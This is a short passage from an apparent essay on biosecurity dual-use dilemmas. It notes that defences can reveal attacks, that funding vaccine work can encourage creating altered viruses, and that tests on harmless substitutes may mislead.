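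However, a defence can reveal the attack it is meant to stop, just as a software patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Another of the 80,000 Hours experts complains about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse it. Funding for defence also gives scientists a reason to create the threat, because a vaccine against an altered virus is more convincing if someone has made the virus and tested the vaccine against it. Funders could pay only for tests on harmless substitutes, but they might discover during an emergency that the real virus behaves differently.
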